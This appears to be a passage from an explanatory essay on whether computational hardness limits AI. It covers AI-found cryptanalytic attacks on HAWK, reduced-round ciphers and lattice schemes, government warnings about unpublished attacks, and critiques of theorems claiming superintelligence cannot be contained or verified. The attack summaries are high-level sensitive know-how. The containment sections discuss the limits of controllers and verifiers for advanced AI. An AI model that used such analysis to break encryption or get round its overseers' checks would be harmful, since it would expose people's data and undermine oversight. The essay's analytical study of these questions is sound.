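A proof that a problem is hard in the worst case would not make such a code safe. If only one key in a million were hard to break, nearly everyone's messages would be exposed. Zhang explains that the problem must be hard for the instances the system generates, and that users must be able to create each instance together with its secret solution. Even if the whole secret is hard to recover, an attacker might still be able to guess parts of it.

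P ≠ NP does not guarantee any of this. Theorists don't expect factoring to be NP-hard, so there could be a fast way to factor numbers even if P ≠ NP. If P = NP, nearly all cryptography would be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice", according to the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, quoted in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

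Attackers often avoid the mathematics by stealing keys or tampering with computers. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency (NSA) tapped the private cables between Google's data centres and placed a back door in a standard for generating random numbers. A USB stick can carry malware to computers with no internet connection. Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is "often among the least of the factors" in how secure a system is. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found mistakes in the software that implements codes before it found any mathematical weaknesses in the codes themselves.

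### Published attacks

The same model then found weaknesses in the codes themselves. One was in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let people check who wrote a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA if anyone built a large enough one. It had survived two years of review in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency.

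HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The person supervising it was not an expert on lattices. One copy of the model had rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from the competition on 29 July.

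For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Matching that gain with the old attack would require a computer 67 million times faster. This supports the view that better methods can help far more than better hardware. But the new attack still takes exponential time, so HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by doubling the size of the keys. That would have removed much of the scheme's appeal.

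The other attacks were on simplified ciphers. AES scrambles a message in repeated rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's safety margin. The table gives the figures from Anthropic, which described its work on LEA and Serpent as preliminary.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Attack found by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | 200 to 800 times faster |
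| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ steps | under 2³⁰ messages and under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | over 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | practical to carry out |

The AES attack is far from practical. The attacker has to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take about a million billion years at a billion messages per second. The attack gains its speed by comparing intermediate results in a way that avoids having to guess one value from 256 possibilities. At first the model kept producing reports that such a well-studied cipher had no easy weaknesses left to find. It made progress only after a researcher prompted it to look for new ideas. It then found the attack in about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

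In November Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys that its AI agents had found with guidance from human experts. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk. Gwern had already pointed out that attacking many keys together can take far less computation per key than attacking one. The US government stopped approving 1024-bit keys for new signatures at the end of 2013, and current keys are much longer.

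The most discussed result came on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers on lattices with computer-checked proofs. One gives a quantum algorithm for attacking the type of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography (codes meant to withstand quantum computers). These lattices consist of k components of size n, and the repeated structure makes the codes faster. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that, for a fixed k, the algorithm takes about

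n^(c log n)

steps, where c is a constant. This eventually grows much more slowly than an exponential. In the standards, however, n is only 256. If we take logarithms to base 2, log n is 8, and the formula gives 2^(64c), so c would only have to be 16 for the attack to need 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. The group, a panel of cryptographers formed in November, estimated that even the weakest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break. Existing attacks are vastly cheaper than that, and they are already hopeless.

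According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on the main lattice codes, and some of its results strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure. Separate attacks that build on the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The group expects improvements to the quantum attack but doesn't know whether they will ever threaten the standards. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards.

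If that confidence is misplaced, the consequences could be serious, because ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare (Martin 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). It usually works alongside an older algorithm, and an attacker would then have to break both.

These results show that AI can find attacks experts have missed, at least on some targets. They are weaker evidence about how many codes AI will break, because we mostly hear about the successes. So far, none of the published attacks breaks a modern code at the strength people normally use.

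### Reports of unpublished attacks

By late November there were rumours of much bigger discoveries. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson as saying he was "virtually certain", based on several reliable sources, that AI companies were holding back cryptographic "bombshells". According to Martin, claims on social media that RSA had been broken were false.

The rumour was partly true. On 2 December three US government bodies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, stated that AI companies had told the government of discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use. They judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum codes faster. In its guidance, the agency told them to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use, according to Matishak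 and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

The NSA did not reveal which systems the discoveries affect or what the companies had found, as Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the security researcher Steven Bellovin points out that the NSA still accepts RSA with keys of at least 3072 bits but no longer trusts many elliptic curves, which are the basis of a newer family of codes. He infers that an AI system has found a better attack on some of those curves and that AI has made no progress on factoring. This is a reasonable guess, but the agency may have had other reasons for its choices.

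Other specialists reacted cautiously. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

The joint statement is strong evidence that unpublished attacks exist, but outsiders can't tell how much these attacks reduce the computation needed to break any particular key. Secrets that must last for decades are at greater risk than most, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and wait for a better attack. SMBlog contrasts government secrets, which the NSA wants to protect for 75 years or more, with shopping histories, which few people would care about keeping private for that long.

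### Hardness as an argument for greater danger

Some researchers use the limits of computation to argue that advanced AI is more dangerous than it seems. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that nobody can build a program that reliably keeps a superintelligence from harming people. Their proof adapts the one for the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm always correctly decides whether running a given program on a given input will harm people.
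2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if T stops, so Harm's verdict on it reveals whether T stops.
4. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof is correct, but it applies to all software, not just superintelligence. No program can decide for every possible phone app whether it is harmful, yet people use phones safely every day. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it isn't obvious a superintelligence would be as safe in practice. That worry is fair, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem would hold even if every AI were harmless, so it provides almost no evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

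The theorem also uses a very demanding definition of containment, which requires a controller that stops every harmful action and allows every harmless one. A controller that blocks whatever it can't prove safe would stop every harmful action, but it would also stop some harmless ones. The theorem does not rule out such a controller, although one that blocked nearly everything would make the AI useless.

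An undecidability theorem rules out a method that works in every case, but particular cases can still be solved. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that run longest before stopping. No method can identify them for every size. In 2016 the record for programs with five internal states was 47,176,870 steps, and Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 other programs of that size might beat it, because nobody had proved that they run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases and produced a computer-checked proof that the record stands.

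*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends this kind of argument to AI systems that rewrite themselves. It starts from Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can decide, for every other program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being safe, unless all programs have that property or none do.

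Real computers are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier could, in principle, check any one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, though the search may be far too long to carry out. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no program can decide whether a safety property holds across all possible finite systems.

Suppose a self-modifying AI follows a rule that turns each version of its program into the next. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for some such rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will remain safe after the change. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having a second AI check the first doesn't help, because a checker able to understand a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need its own checker.

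Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system's safety can be certified to last only once its behaviour stops changing, but this does not follow for every individual system. For example, a program could answer every question with the number of times it has been updated. Its behaviour would change with every update, yet we can easily prove that it would never give a dangerous instruction. An engineer could also build a system that adopts only changes that come with a proof of safety, which a simple program can check. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such designs, but says they give up some generality.

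The size of that sacrifice is a practical matter. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. They then checked several such properties for networks that help drones avoid collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. Leading AI models are vastly larger, and nobody can write down a precise definition of harm for a verifier to check. These are good reasons to worry about verifying advanced AI, and they don't depend on Rice's theorem.

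Gumbau Mezquita adds that the results don't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe. The same caution applies to the ceiling argument. Someone who dismisses NP-hardness because it concerns the worst case can't consistently treat undecidability as proof that AI is uncontrollable, and the reverse is also true.

### What a real bound would require

Gwern thinks complexity classes show at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent. To establish a real limit on what an AI could do, someone would have to work out how much ability it gains from a given amount of data and computation, and how well it would then do on a range of actual tasks. They would also have to allow for any extra resources it could acquire, and estimate the economic, military or social effects.

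Consider the risk that someone using AI steals a hospital's patient records within a year. Suppose that the thief has a one in a million chance of breaking the encryption, a 5% chance of finding an unrepaired flaw in the hospital's software and a 10% chance of tricking an employee. If these are independent, the total risk is about

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%.

A proof that nobody can break the encryption would leave this figure almost unchanged. If a better AI doubled the other two chances, the risk would rise to 28%.

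To put an upper limit on the hospital's risk, we would therefore need to limit the estimated risk from every route of attack, including attacks by AI systems that don't exist yet. Cryptographers publish estimates of how many operations it takes to break a code and revise them when someone finds a better attack. Nobody has comparable estimates of how hard it is to trick an employee or find an overlooked flaw.
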